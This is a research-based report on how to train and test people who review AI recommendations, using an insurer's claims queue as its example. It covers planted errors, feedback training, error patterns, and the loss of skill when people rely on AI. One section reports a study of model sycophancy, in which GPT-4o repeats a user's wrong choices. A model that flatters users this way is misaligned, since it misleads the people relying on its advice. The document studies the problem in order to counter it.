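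### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A precise catch rate is of little use if handlers can spot planted errors by signs that real errors lack. Airports have years of experience with planted threats, and many use software that inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real luggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimated that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners at the airport studied caught 88% of the inserted threats on average, but some may have learned to spot bad editing.

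A test made only of planted errors that a careful person can find in the material itself will also miss errors that depend on outside knowledge, including many omissions. Dong and colleagues excluded any planted errors that experts couldn't identify from the video alone. Yet one real video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI flagged this error, but all 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

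Some evidence links test results to performance in real work. British breast-screening readers take an annual test on a set of selected cases. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *British Society of Breast Radiology*, compared the test scores of 447 readers with their results from three years of practice. Readers who found more cancers in practice had higher test scores and also recalled more healthy women. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* reports that, among 41 readers, those who caught more cancers in a test tended to improve more in practice (a correlation of 0.69). Those with fewer false alarms tended to improve less, so readiness to flag scans may explain part of the link.

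These tests used medical images, so the same may not hold for a claims queue. The insurer could make its planted errors more realistic by copying faults found by re-working, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. If the most common real fault is a missing refund, missing refunds should also be the most common planted error, even though a wrong name is easier to insert.

### Planting errors in live work

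Testing handlers on their ordinary queue avoids the extra alertness an exam would cause, but it could affect real customers. If a handler approves a planted overpayment, the software has to stop the money before it leaves. A planted refusal is riskier, because a software failure could leave someone stranded abroad without help. Anthropic avoided this danger by changing only the text of the prompt, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. An insurer could use copies of closed claims, as long as the handler can't recognise them and the test doesn't delay real claims.

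Staff also have an interest in knowing that their employer is testing them. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. The ICO's *Human review* suggests that organisations consider "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. An employer can tell staff that the queue will sometimes contain planted errors without identifying them. The announcement will probably make people more suspicious for a while, so the measured catch rate may be too high. But staff who discover a secret test may stop trusting the queue or their managers.

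The scores need the most care when they are used against individuals. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening. If handlers had to make at least 14 catches out of 20 to pass, someone with a true catch rate of 75% would fail about one time in five by chance.

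## Training people to find errors

An insurer whose handlers miss half the planted errors will probably consider training them, but what the training should contain is much less obvious. *AI-literacy training* teaches people what models can do, how they fail and how to question their output, perhaps through a talk on why models invent references. In *practice on faulty outputs*, handlers receive old recommendations that contain mistakes and try to mark each mistake. In *practice with feedback*, handlers approve or reject one recommendation at a time and learn immediately after each decision whether they overlooked something, such as a £400 refund the airline had already paid.

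AI literacy training is the easiest of these to deliver to a whole workforce, since one talk can serve every department, but it may not help anyone catch a wrong recommendation.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six invented patient cases, and could consult or ignore diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

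Three doctors who didn't know which version a participant had received then marked the answers. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians with the unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint, 9.1 to 18.9 in the journal version). The diagnosis that physicians put first was also right less often with the planted errors (76.1%) than with the unaltered recommendations (90.5%).

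These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation affects a doctor who reads it. Half the cases in the second group came with sound advice, and only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial can't show whether the training works, because every participant had taken it. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, gives the aim as measuring automation bias among doctors. To test the training itself, the researchers would have needed untrained physicians too, some shown planted errors and some not. If the errors had lowered the untrained physicians' scores by 25 points, the training would have prevented 11 points of that loss. If their scores had also fallen by 14 points, the training would have made no difference. The trial does show that doctors can still follow a model's mistakes after 20 hours of training,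 even when they know it makes them.

Two related trials have the same gap because they also recruited only AI-trained doctors: *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, with 60 participants, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72.

### A four-minute lesson

School experiments do compare people who had a lesson with people who didn't, though the lessons are much shorter. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 final-year students in Estonia eight maths puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and four of the solutions were wrong. Before starting, 19 students spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use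 it sensibly, with examples of real mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction.

| | Read the lesson | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted ChatGPT's wrong solutions | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Ignored ChatGPT's correct solutions | 36.8% | 19.1% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the one in the second row is statistically significant. Counting rejected wrong solutions as hits and rejected correct ones as false alarms gives a *d′* of about 0.37 for the students who read the lesson and 0.73 for those who didn't. The lesson may therefore have made students worse at telling good advice from bad, although a sample of 36 is too small to be sure.

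Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson simply put students off ChatGPT, because a general aversion should also have reduced their use of wrong solutions. This inference seems hasty, since students' use of wrong solutions did fall by seven points, and the study was too small to distinguish a modest fall from none. Slightly more suspicion of all ChatGPT's solutions would explain both rows.

The students rejected 69 wrong solutions but then found the right answer for only 22 of them, a problem that no lesson about ChatGPT could have fixed. Students who took longer to decide adopted fewer wrong solutions but also ignored more correct ones, so taking more time wasn't enough on its own. The lesson didn't change how long students took.

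The lesson's brevity may not be the whole explanation. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, and suggest that people may trust a real language model differently from the simulated systems in earlier experiments. Or the students may already have known about ChatGPT's limitations. Those who read the lesson reported learning more than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limits.

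### A two-hour workshop

A longer lesson that included practice did better, at least on what the researchers measured. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 attended a two-hour workshop and 40 did not. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Pupils then worked in small groups with a goal and a draft prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked follow-up questions.

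Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final scores were modestly higher.

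The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The results also exclude 27 pupils who took the workshop but missed the test. If those pupils were less keen than the rest, the workshop will look more effective than it was.

The results probably differ from Estonia's partly because the French pupils had practised and partly because the tasks were different. The French pupils could ask the chatbot again, which the workshop had trained them to do. The Estonian students had a screenshot and a yes-or-no decision, which is closer to what a handler with an approve button faces. Clerc and colleagues also state that their measures leave out checking facts against outside sources. The workshop taught pupils to notice a poor question and an incomplete answer, but not to check an answer against a source document such as the hospital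 letter.

### Learning to ask without leading

Training people can also improve the advice they get from a model without making them better at judging it. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tested whether people could learn to avoid *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Sixty adults, with an average age of 50 and little experience of chatbots, ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, two before the training and two after. In each situation, they ranked the items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking.

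All 60 participants watched a video about AI that included a warning about sycophancy. After that, 28 of them learned general rules for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for the model agreeing with them, keep their own assumptions out of the prompt, and ask for criticism and evidence.

After the special training, the model was less likely to repeat a user's wrong choice in the same position. Relative to the change in the other group, the odds of this fell to about a quarter (odds ratio 0.26, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.73). But users' wrong choices still appeared somewhere in its advice about as often as before, and people's final rankings were not significantly better. The group given this training also started with more same-position copying, so part of the fall may be a return to the average.

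Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that a model may reuse whatever is prominent in the conversation, even without any tendency to please the user. If so, asking it to be critical won't help much once the conversation contains the wrong item. A handler can at least leave their guess out of the question, by asking "What excess applies under this policy?" instead of "There's no excess, is there?" The policy document is a better source than the model's answer to either question.

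These studies measured different things, so they don't really contradict one another. Asking a better question, getting better advice and rejecting bad advice are separate skills, and a reviewer mainly needs the last. Only the Estonian experiment compared how well taught and untaught people rejected bad advice, and it was the smallest of the three studies.

### What medical students noticed

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise for 185 second-year medical students. The students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, ranked the possible diagnoses in a case, and then ranked them again with a chatbot's help. With the chatbot, 65 students became more accurate, 26 became less accurate, and the other 94 did not change. Students with the weakest initial answers improved the most.

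The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those whose answers got worse and those whose answers improved both reported more influence than those whose accuracy hadn't changed. They could tell that the chatbot had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had helped or hurt their accuracy. Everyone had the lecture, so the exercise can't show what effect the lecture had.

The case may be more useful as teaching material than as evidence. Students who write down the right diagnosis, change it on the chatbot's advice and then learn the answer experience overreliance firsthand. Hayden and colleagues recommend following the case with a teacher-led discussion. An insurer could run a similar exercise with a closed claim by having handlers write down an amount before they see the model's.

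### Why a course's own questionnaire is weak evidence

Many courses end by asking people how much they learned. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a language model going through its training, then rated their own AI literacy. They averaged 55.2, against 51.4 in a comparison group, a respectable difference of a little over half a standard deviation. But the scores reflect what participants think they know, and the study was about whether people resist persuasion by AI rather than whether they find errors.

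The French pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking habits did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they scored. A claims manager who wants to know whether a course worked should therefore plant some errors a few weeks after it ends, then measure what share of them staff catch and how often staff flag correct recommendations as wrong.

### Warnings and early failures

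The simplest lesson is a one-sentence warning that the AI can be wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which people played clinicians and classified tissue images as healthy or diseased. The rule was easy because it depended only on whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave advice that was sometimes wrong, and its errors always went in the same direction.

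In the first experiment, with 175 university students, some learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Both statements describe the same accuracy, but the students who heard about the errors were less inclined to follow bad advice. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be mistaken or biased also helped. The third experiment added a group with no AI. People with the AI and a warning did better than people with the AI alone, but made more errors than people who worked unaided.

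Anyone who looked at the cells could see these errors, which may be why a warning was enough to help. But an Estonian student who distrusted ChatGPT still had to solve the puzzle. A warning can prompt a handler to compare two dates, but the handler won't learn from it that section 7 of the policy exists. Still, a warning takes almost no effort, so the insurer might as well tell its staff that 40 in every 1,000 recommendations are wrong rather than that 96% are right.

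Vicente and Matute review older studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the outset followed its advice less often afterwards. They add that a bad first impression can also make people too reluctant to use the system. Early failures do not always make people more cautious, since three wrong suggestions at the start of the emissions experiment made no noticeable difference. One possible reason is that people have to notice a failure to learn from it. If participants missed the three errors and nobody pointed them out, the AI would have seemed right each time.

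### Teaching where a particular model fails

A general warning doesn't say where to look. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, examine a more specific approach, in which people learn the kinds of question that a particular model tends to get wrong. They use two measures to decide which patterns are worth teaching:

coverage = faults that fit the pattern / all faults

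error ratio = faulty outputs that fit the pattern / sound outputs that fit the pattern

Suppose the insurer re-works 1,000 recommendations and finds 40 faults. Two invented patterns show why it needs both measures.

| Pattern | Faulty | Sound | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The airline may refund the flight | 16 | 48 | 40% | 0.33 |
| The claim has more than ten pages of attachments | 30 | 570 | 75% | 0.05 |

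Long attachments account for more of the faults, but a handler who learned that pattern would have to be on guard in 600 claims to catch 30 faults. The refund pattern applies to only 64 claims, one in four of which is faulty, and a handler can also act on it. Stringham and colleagues used an error ratio of 0.5 as their cut-off, meaning the model is wrong at least one time in three, but they suggest 0.33 could be enough in areas like medical diagnosis.

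In a test of the teaching, 20 people said whether they would use a model for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses and answered again. Eighteen participants got better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large. Those without graduate-level training in computer science improved more than those with it.

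The results varied by subject. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 60% to 92% for elementary maths, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. People seem to have matched questions in the latter two subjects to descriptions that didn't clearly fit them. A handler who has learned that "the model misses airline refunds" could make a similar mistake, such as giving a hotel booking less attention because it isn't a flight.

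The study had no control group, and participants saw the same questions twice, so some of the gain may come from familiarity. The participants were also doctoral students in language technology and their friends. An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues also taught people such patterns, but their answers did not improve when they worked with a language model. Stringham and colleagues attribute this to a poor automatic method for finding the patterns, and to the fact that someone can know a model is likely to be wrong without being able to answer the question themselves. The second problem is smaller for reviewers, who can refer a doubtful case to somebody else.

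A more serious difficulty is that better models have fewer error patterns to teach. On one set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five patterns above the cut-off, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. Both models are now old. The errors of recent models in *Humanity's First Exam* were hard to predict even from very similar questions, so they may not follow any pattern that a person could remember. Error patterns that come from how a job is set up may last longer, though. If the software never gives the model the airline's correspondence, even a more capable model will keep missing refunds.

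### Practice with feedback on each judgement

Some of the best evidence for feedback comes from a different task, telling AI-generated text from human writing. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages and asked which passage in each pair was written by a person and which by GPT-4o. Some participants learned the answer after each pair, and the rest saw only their total score at the end.

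| | Feedback after each pair | No feedback until the end |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 65.1% | 55.4% |
| 95% interval | 62.4% to 67.8% | 52.0% to 58.7% |

People without feedback did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Those with feedback received no tips from the researchers, but their odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each pair.

Feedback did more to improve how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The two groups were about equally confident on average, but people without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt surest, and did worse than chance when they gave the highest confidence rating. Feedback largely removed this problem, and it seems to have done so partly by making people rely much less on a misleading clue, which was to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Reviewers of recommended actions could benefit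 from similar feedback if they tend to assume that a smoothly written summary is a careful one.

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared feedback with other kinds of teaching in an experiment with 1,200 people in the US. Participants had to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Some read written tips, some saw the tips illustrated, some played a game, some judged images and got feedback without any tips, and some learned how AI produces images. The teaching improved recognition of fakes by up to 13 percentage points. Unlike the Estonian students, the participants did not become more suspicious of real photographs.

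Handlers can't be expected to make similar gains. People can learn to recognise machine-made text and pictures by looking at enough examples, because the signs are in the text or picture itself. Handlers already know that a model wrote the recommendation. They have to judge whether the customer is owed £1,200, and the wording of the summary may give no sign of that. Forty rounds of feedback on summaries alone might only teach them to trust their impression of the writing.

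The feedback would have to reward handlers for checking the right documents. For example, the screen could tell a handler that the payment was £400 too high and then open the refund notice they had skipped. It should also tell handlers when they approved a sound claim without opening anything, because otherwise they will learn that they don't need to check. Ordinary cases teach the same lesson when most claims are sound, because approving them unchecked usually works.

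Most of the feedback handlers get in everyday work comes from customers complaining about refusals. A handler who learns only from complaints will gradually become more generous, and may become worse at catching errors that cost the insurer money.

The share of faulty cases in training also matters, because the prevalence effect was stronger with feedback in the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined. When most practice claims are sound, hearing "correct" after each approval encourages people to keep approving. Practice cases should therefore include a much higher share of faults than the real queue, but handlers may then return to work expecting too many faults. A trainer could begin with half the cases faulty and reduce the share over several sessions, though nobody seems to have tried this with model recommendations.

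Airports come closest to giving staff feedback on the job. Their X-ray software inserts images of weapons into scans of bags, and screeners normally learn straight away that the weapon was not real and whether they caught it, so the images train screeners as well as test them. But if the images are unrealistic, the feedback may only teach screeners to recognise bad editing.

### The Red Pen Review

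The Red Pen Review is an exercise that a US Marine wrote for a two-hour course on working with AI. Participants receive three documents that look like ordinary military paperwork drafted by a model. They spend 10 to 15 minutes marking what they would change or check, compare notes in pairs, and then go through the errors with the instructor.

| Document | Planted errors | What exposes them |
|---|---|---|
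| Recommendation for a medal | A "47% reduction" and 156 hours saved per quarter, with no source; a reference to an official message that doesn't exist; "highest mark in the regiment" | The unit's records and the list of official messages |
| Procedure for new arrivals | A real order with the wrong revision letter; an invented form number; rooms and times that nobody supplied; no medical, dental or finance stops | The current order, and knowledge of how new arrivals check in |
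| Report on a training event | A pass rate of "98.7%"; credit to the wrong section; claims of a record that nobody can confirm; recommendations that only repeat the observations | The original results, and a close reading of the report |

Participants ask six questions about the document: do the references exist, can they verify the facts and figures, is the document consistent, does the procedure match what really happens, does the text say anything substantive once the adjectives are removed, and would they sign it? A worksheet also has space to note what the model got right, such as the format and the standard closing phrases, so that people don't throw away a usable draft.

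In the discussion afterwards, the instructor asks for a show of hands on each error before revealing it. For the second document, the instructor asks who looked up the form number and who noticed the missing stops. According to the teaching notes, most groups catch one but not the other. People will probably remember what an omission is if they checked every reference and then learned that new arrivals never see a doctor.

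There appear to be no published results on whether people who take the exercise catch more errors afterwards. The remark about most groups is an instructor's impression, given without counts.

Before using the exercise, an insurer should also add two or three documents without errors, to show who can leave sound work alone. All three current documents are faulty, and the notes suggest that anyone who finds one error or none should look again. That advice suits these documents but prepares staff poorly for a queue in which 96 in 100 recommendations are sound. Staff should also have to decide whether to approve, change, reject or refer each document, because a person can mark a figure as doubtful and still approve the document.

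### What a qualification should assess

A certificate for finishing a course confirms attendance, and the doctors in Pakistan had all finished theirs. A written exam can also show that someone knows what an invented reference is, but a handler who knows that may still not open the attachments to check.

The tests for British breast-screening readers and for airport screeners measure what people catch in realistic material to which the examiners already know the answers. A qualification for reviewers could work the same way, testing them on unseen recommendations from their own line of work and marking their catch rate and false-alarm rate separately. A pass in travel claims would be weak evidence that someone could review drug prescriptions, and any pass would go out of date when the model or the policy changed.

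### A training sequence

The table below arranges these steps in an order that a claims team could follow. Nobody has tested the full sequence, but the last column gives the evidence for each step.

| Step | What the handlers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learn the job | Settle claims from the original documents, without the model | Not tested as training for reviewers, but experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than beginners |
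| 2. Hear how often the model is wrong | Learn that 40 recommendations in 1,000 fail the standard | Tested. Warnings reduced the use of wrong advice on an easy task, while the Estonian lesson had no clear effect on it |
| 3. Learn two or three failure patterns | Study the faults that audits find most often, such as missed refunds | Partly tested, on 20 people with no untaught group |
| 4. Mark up faulty and clean examples | Do a version of the Red Pen Review with closed claims, then discuss it | Not tested |
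| 5. Decide cases with feedback | Approve, change, reject or refer each claim, then see the answer and the document that settles it | Tested for spotting AI-written text and AI-made images, but not for approving actions |
| 6. Take a test on new cases | Review unseen claims some weeks later, without feedback | A measurement and not a lesson. Scores on such tests are related to real results in breast screening |
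| 7. Meet planted errors in the queue | Get an explanation after each one, caught or missed | Common in airports, but not tested for model recommendations |

The first step takes the longest and is the one employers will most want to skip, since the model is supposed to save people from doing it. But this step lets a handler notice a missing refund, and professional skill can fade without use. If time is short, it is better to cut the four-minute lecture than the fifth step.

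An insurer could test fairly cheaply whether the sequence works for its own staff. It could train a random half of its 40 handlers in January and the other half in March, and plant 20 errors in each person's queue in February. The half not yet trained would serve as an untrained comparison group, which the trial in Pakistan lacked. With 400 planted errors in each group, the difference between the two catch rates would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, or somewhat more because some handlers are better than others at catching errors.

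## Keeping the subject knowledge that checking needs

Reviewers need to know the job to notice a missing step, such as a search for airline refunds. Handlers have usually learned the job by settling claims themselves, but the model now does much of that work.

An experienced handler may lose a skill, and a new one may never acquire it. The insurer has to compare the same person's unaided work before and after a period with the model to detect a loss, and compare beginners who use the model with beginners who don't to detect a failure to learn. Tracking a beginner's scores isn't enough, because even if they rise every month, the beginner might have improved faster without the model.

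### Practising with answers or with hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on beginners, in which nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised maths. Some used GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, which would give them the answer. Others used a version, designed with teachers' help, that gave hints. A control group had only a textbook and notes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

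| Practised with | Practice results, compared with the control group | Exam results, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on request | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Hints | 127% better | About the same |

The hints prevented the harm, but students who had them learned no more than students with a textbook, despite doing far better in practice. A teacher who looked only at the practice results would have expected both AI groups to learn more than the textbook group. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who used AI were also too optimistic about how much they were learning.

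*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect after about ten minutes. In the second experiment, 585 US adults worked on fractions, about half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 71% of these, and those who had worked alone solved 77%. Assistant users who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so these two groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on a pretest.

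The answer-seekers also skipped more of the final problems (13%) than people who had worked alone (7%). Some of what they lost may therefore have been patience rather than knowledge. They faced no penalty for skipping, so people whose jobs depend on the work might persist longer.

### When complete answers still teach

Complete answers don't always prevent learning. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 medical trainees in China learned to recognise lung cancer on scans. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model. It outlined the suspicious spot and gave a probability of cancer. In the first experiment, some trainees had this help only in a 25-minute workshop, some only while judging 30 new scans, some both times and some never.

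| | Judged scans without AI | Judged scans with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop without AI | 67.8% right | 75.5% right |
| Workshop with AI | 71.0% right | 81.3% right |

Trainees who had the AI in the workshop did slightly better afterwards without it. In the second experiment, trainees who had the AI for the first 15 scans and then lost it judged 87.7% of the next 15 correctly, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had never had it.

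He and colleagues think this worked because the scan stayed in full view and trainees still had to reach their own diagnosis. The trainees could also win a cash prize. A student with a chatbot can copy the answer without attempting the problem, and a handler can approve a payment without opening the hospital letter. If He and colleagues are right, whether a handler learns from the model depends largely on whether they still read the file.

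However, the trainees didn't clearly get better at rejecting bad advice. The AI misjudged five of the 30 scans. Trainees who had the AI while judging scans disagreed with it on about two-thirds of these five, whether or not they had also had it in the workshop. Having the AI in the workshop mainly made them less likely to reject its correct judgements (15.5% of the time instead of 22.8%). If disagreement counts as an objection, their ability to tell the AI's wrong judgements from its correct ones (*d′*) rose from about 1.2 to 1.4, entirely because they objected to fewer correct judgements. The workshop with AI did appear to help trainees reject the AI's errors under a stricter cut-off for counting its output as a cancer call, so this result is unsettled.

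In a longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items without its help. Accuracy rose by 21% on average with the chatbot's help, but by the fourth week, accuracy on the new items had fallen by 15.3%.

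This is weaker evidence of lost skill than it sounds, because people also judged items before each round of conversations, and their accuracy on those did not change significantly over the month. A lasting loss should have lowered accuracy both before and after. Tiredness, or a habit of waiting for the chatbot's view, might explain a drop that appeared only after the conversations. Everyone used the chatbot, so the study can't show what would have happened without it. Each unaided test also included only four new items per person.

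### What patent lawyers learned in three months

The study closest to a reviewer's job is *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026), which ended by testing how well patent lawyers reviewed an application without AI. It enrolled 133 lawyers at 11 US firms and gave two-thirds of them, chosen at random, an AI drafting assistant for three months. After 90 days, the drafts by lawyers with the assistant were 0.38 standard deviations better, according to *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026).

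In Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, only lawyers with at least seven years' experience did better on average in the unaided review after using the AI. Among junior lawyers, there were more strong scores but also more low ones. Autor told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

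The study had too few junior lawyers to support that conclusion. A summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that the senior lawyers gained 0.45 standard deviations and that only 24 juniors did the unaided review, seven of whom had not been given the AI. With groups that small, the margin of error is roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so a gain or loss among the juniors as large as the seniors' gain could have gone undetected. Google also built the tool, paid for the research, and employs six of the seven authors.

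The result suggests that after three months of producing better drafts with AI, the juniors were no better at reviewing than colleagues who had drafted alone. An employer could easily miss this, because the drafts had improved. Even at face value, the result doesn't show that AI damaged the juniors' judgement.

### Did experienced endoscopists lose their skill?

The most widely discussed evidence about experienced staff comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared Polish endoscopists' unaided examinations before and after their clinics began using such software routinely. Sánchez reports that the share of these examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, but treats this as a signal rather than proof,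 because other things, such as the mix of patients, could also have changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. The table gives the share of these in which they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
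|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but they kept little of that improvement once it was off. Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement between those phases nearly disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

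The Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations when they did their unaided ones, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose anything. The trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss, because the 95% interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

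Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline in the three years after the AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can improve with practice over that time, which could hide a loss of skill. There is evidence that experienced staff lose skill, but it is not conclusive, and it concerns spotting things in images. A claims handler's knowledge of refunds and exclusions may fade at a different rate.

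### Why regulators want pilots to fly by hand

Airlines faced this problem well before language models. In January 2013 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, issued a safety alert after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual flying errors. The FAA accepted that autopilots had made flying safer and more precise. But it was concerned that using them continuously gives pilots no practice at flying manually, and could leave them less able to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into a dangerous state.

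In an alert, the FAA advised airlines to have crews fly by hand when the workload was low, for example during some cruise flight, which let pilots practise when a small mistake was unlikely to matter (NBAA, 2013). The European regulator, EASA, has revised its own bulletin on the subject, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), so the concern has persisted even though automation has improved over the past decade. Neither the alert nor the rise in errors proves that occasional hand-flying preserves the skills a pilot needs in an emergency.

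The comparison between pilots and claims handlers also has limits. A pilot who flies badly can see the aircraft drift off course, but a handler who forgets to look for a refund sees nothing wrong, so someone else has to compare the result with the full file. But an insurer can let handlers practise on difficult claims, because it can hold the payment until a colleague has checked their work.

### Four remedies and their costs

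The calculations below use the earlier invented figures of 15 minutes to settle a claim from the documents and 5 minutes to check a draft.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided cases: each handler settles one claim in 20 without the model | Similar to the advice to pilots, but untested for reviewers | Twenty claims take 110 minutes instead of 100 |
| Hints before answers: the screen says "check when the illness began" before it gives a sum | Prevented the harm in Turkey, without improving on a textbook | Someone has to write the hints, and handlers take longer |
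| Rotation: one week in eight spent settling claims | Untested | About 8% fewer claims |
| Supervised entry-level work: new staff settle claims before they review any | Indirect. Experienced lawyers learned more while using AI, and experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better | Months of slower work, and a senior colleague's time |

Unaided cases seem to be the best use of handlers' time, because the insurer can also use these claims as its audit sample if it picks them at random. Rotation adds about the same ten minutes for each claim settled by hand, but a handler who spends a whole week on claims also phones the hospital and argues with the airline, which is probably how people learn that refund notices arrive late.

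Hints suit learners better than experienced staff, who may only find them slow. The cancer experiments suggest that hiding the answer isn't essential if people have to study the case anyway. An insurer could get a similar effect by having new claims handlers enter a sum before the recommendation appears.

Supervised entry-level work is the most expensive remedy. Managers who save money by giving the model the simple claims may have left before the shortage of skilled reviewers appears. He and colleagues note that much of the loss falls on the workers who didn't learn. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's productivity gains come largely from people who built their expertise before AI existed. If so, an insurer could stop training beginners and see no fall in its catch rate until its experienced handlers began to retire.

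Simple claims are also the ones beginners normally start with. If the model settles them without review, a new handler's first cases will be the difficult ones. The insurer may need to keep some simple claims for training, even though the model could settle them more cheaply.

### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Staff can let some skills lapse. Few insurers would make handlers practise long multiplication, because a calculator does it reliably and anyone can repeat the sum. The same could be true of checking for refunds, if software queried the airline on every claim and blocked payment until it had an answer. Handlers then wouldn't need to remember to check.

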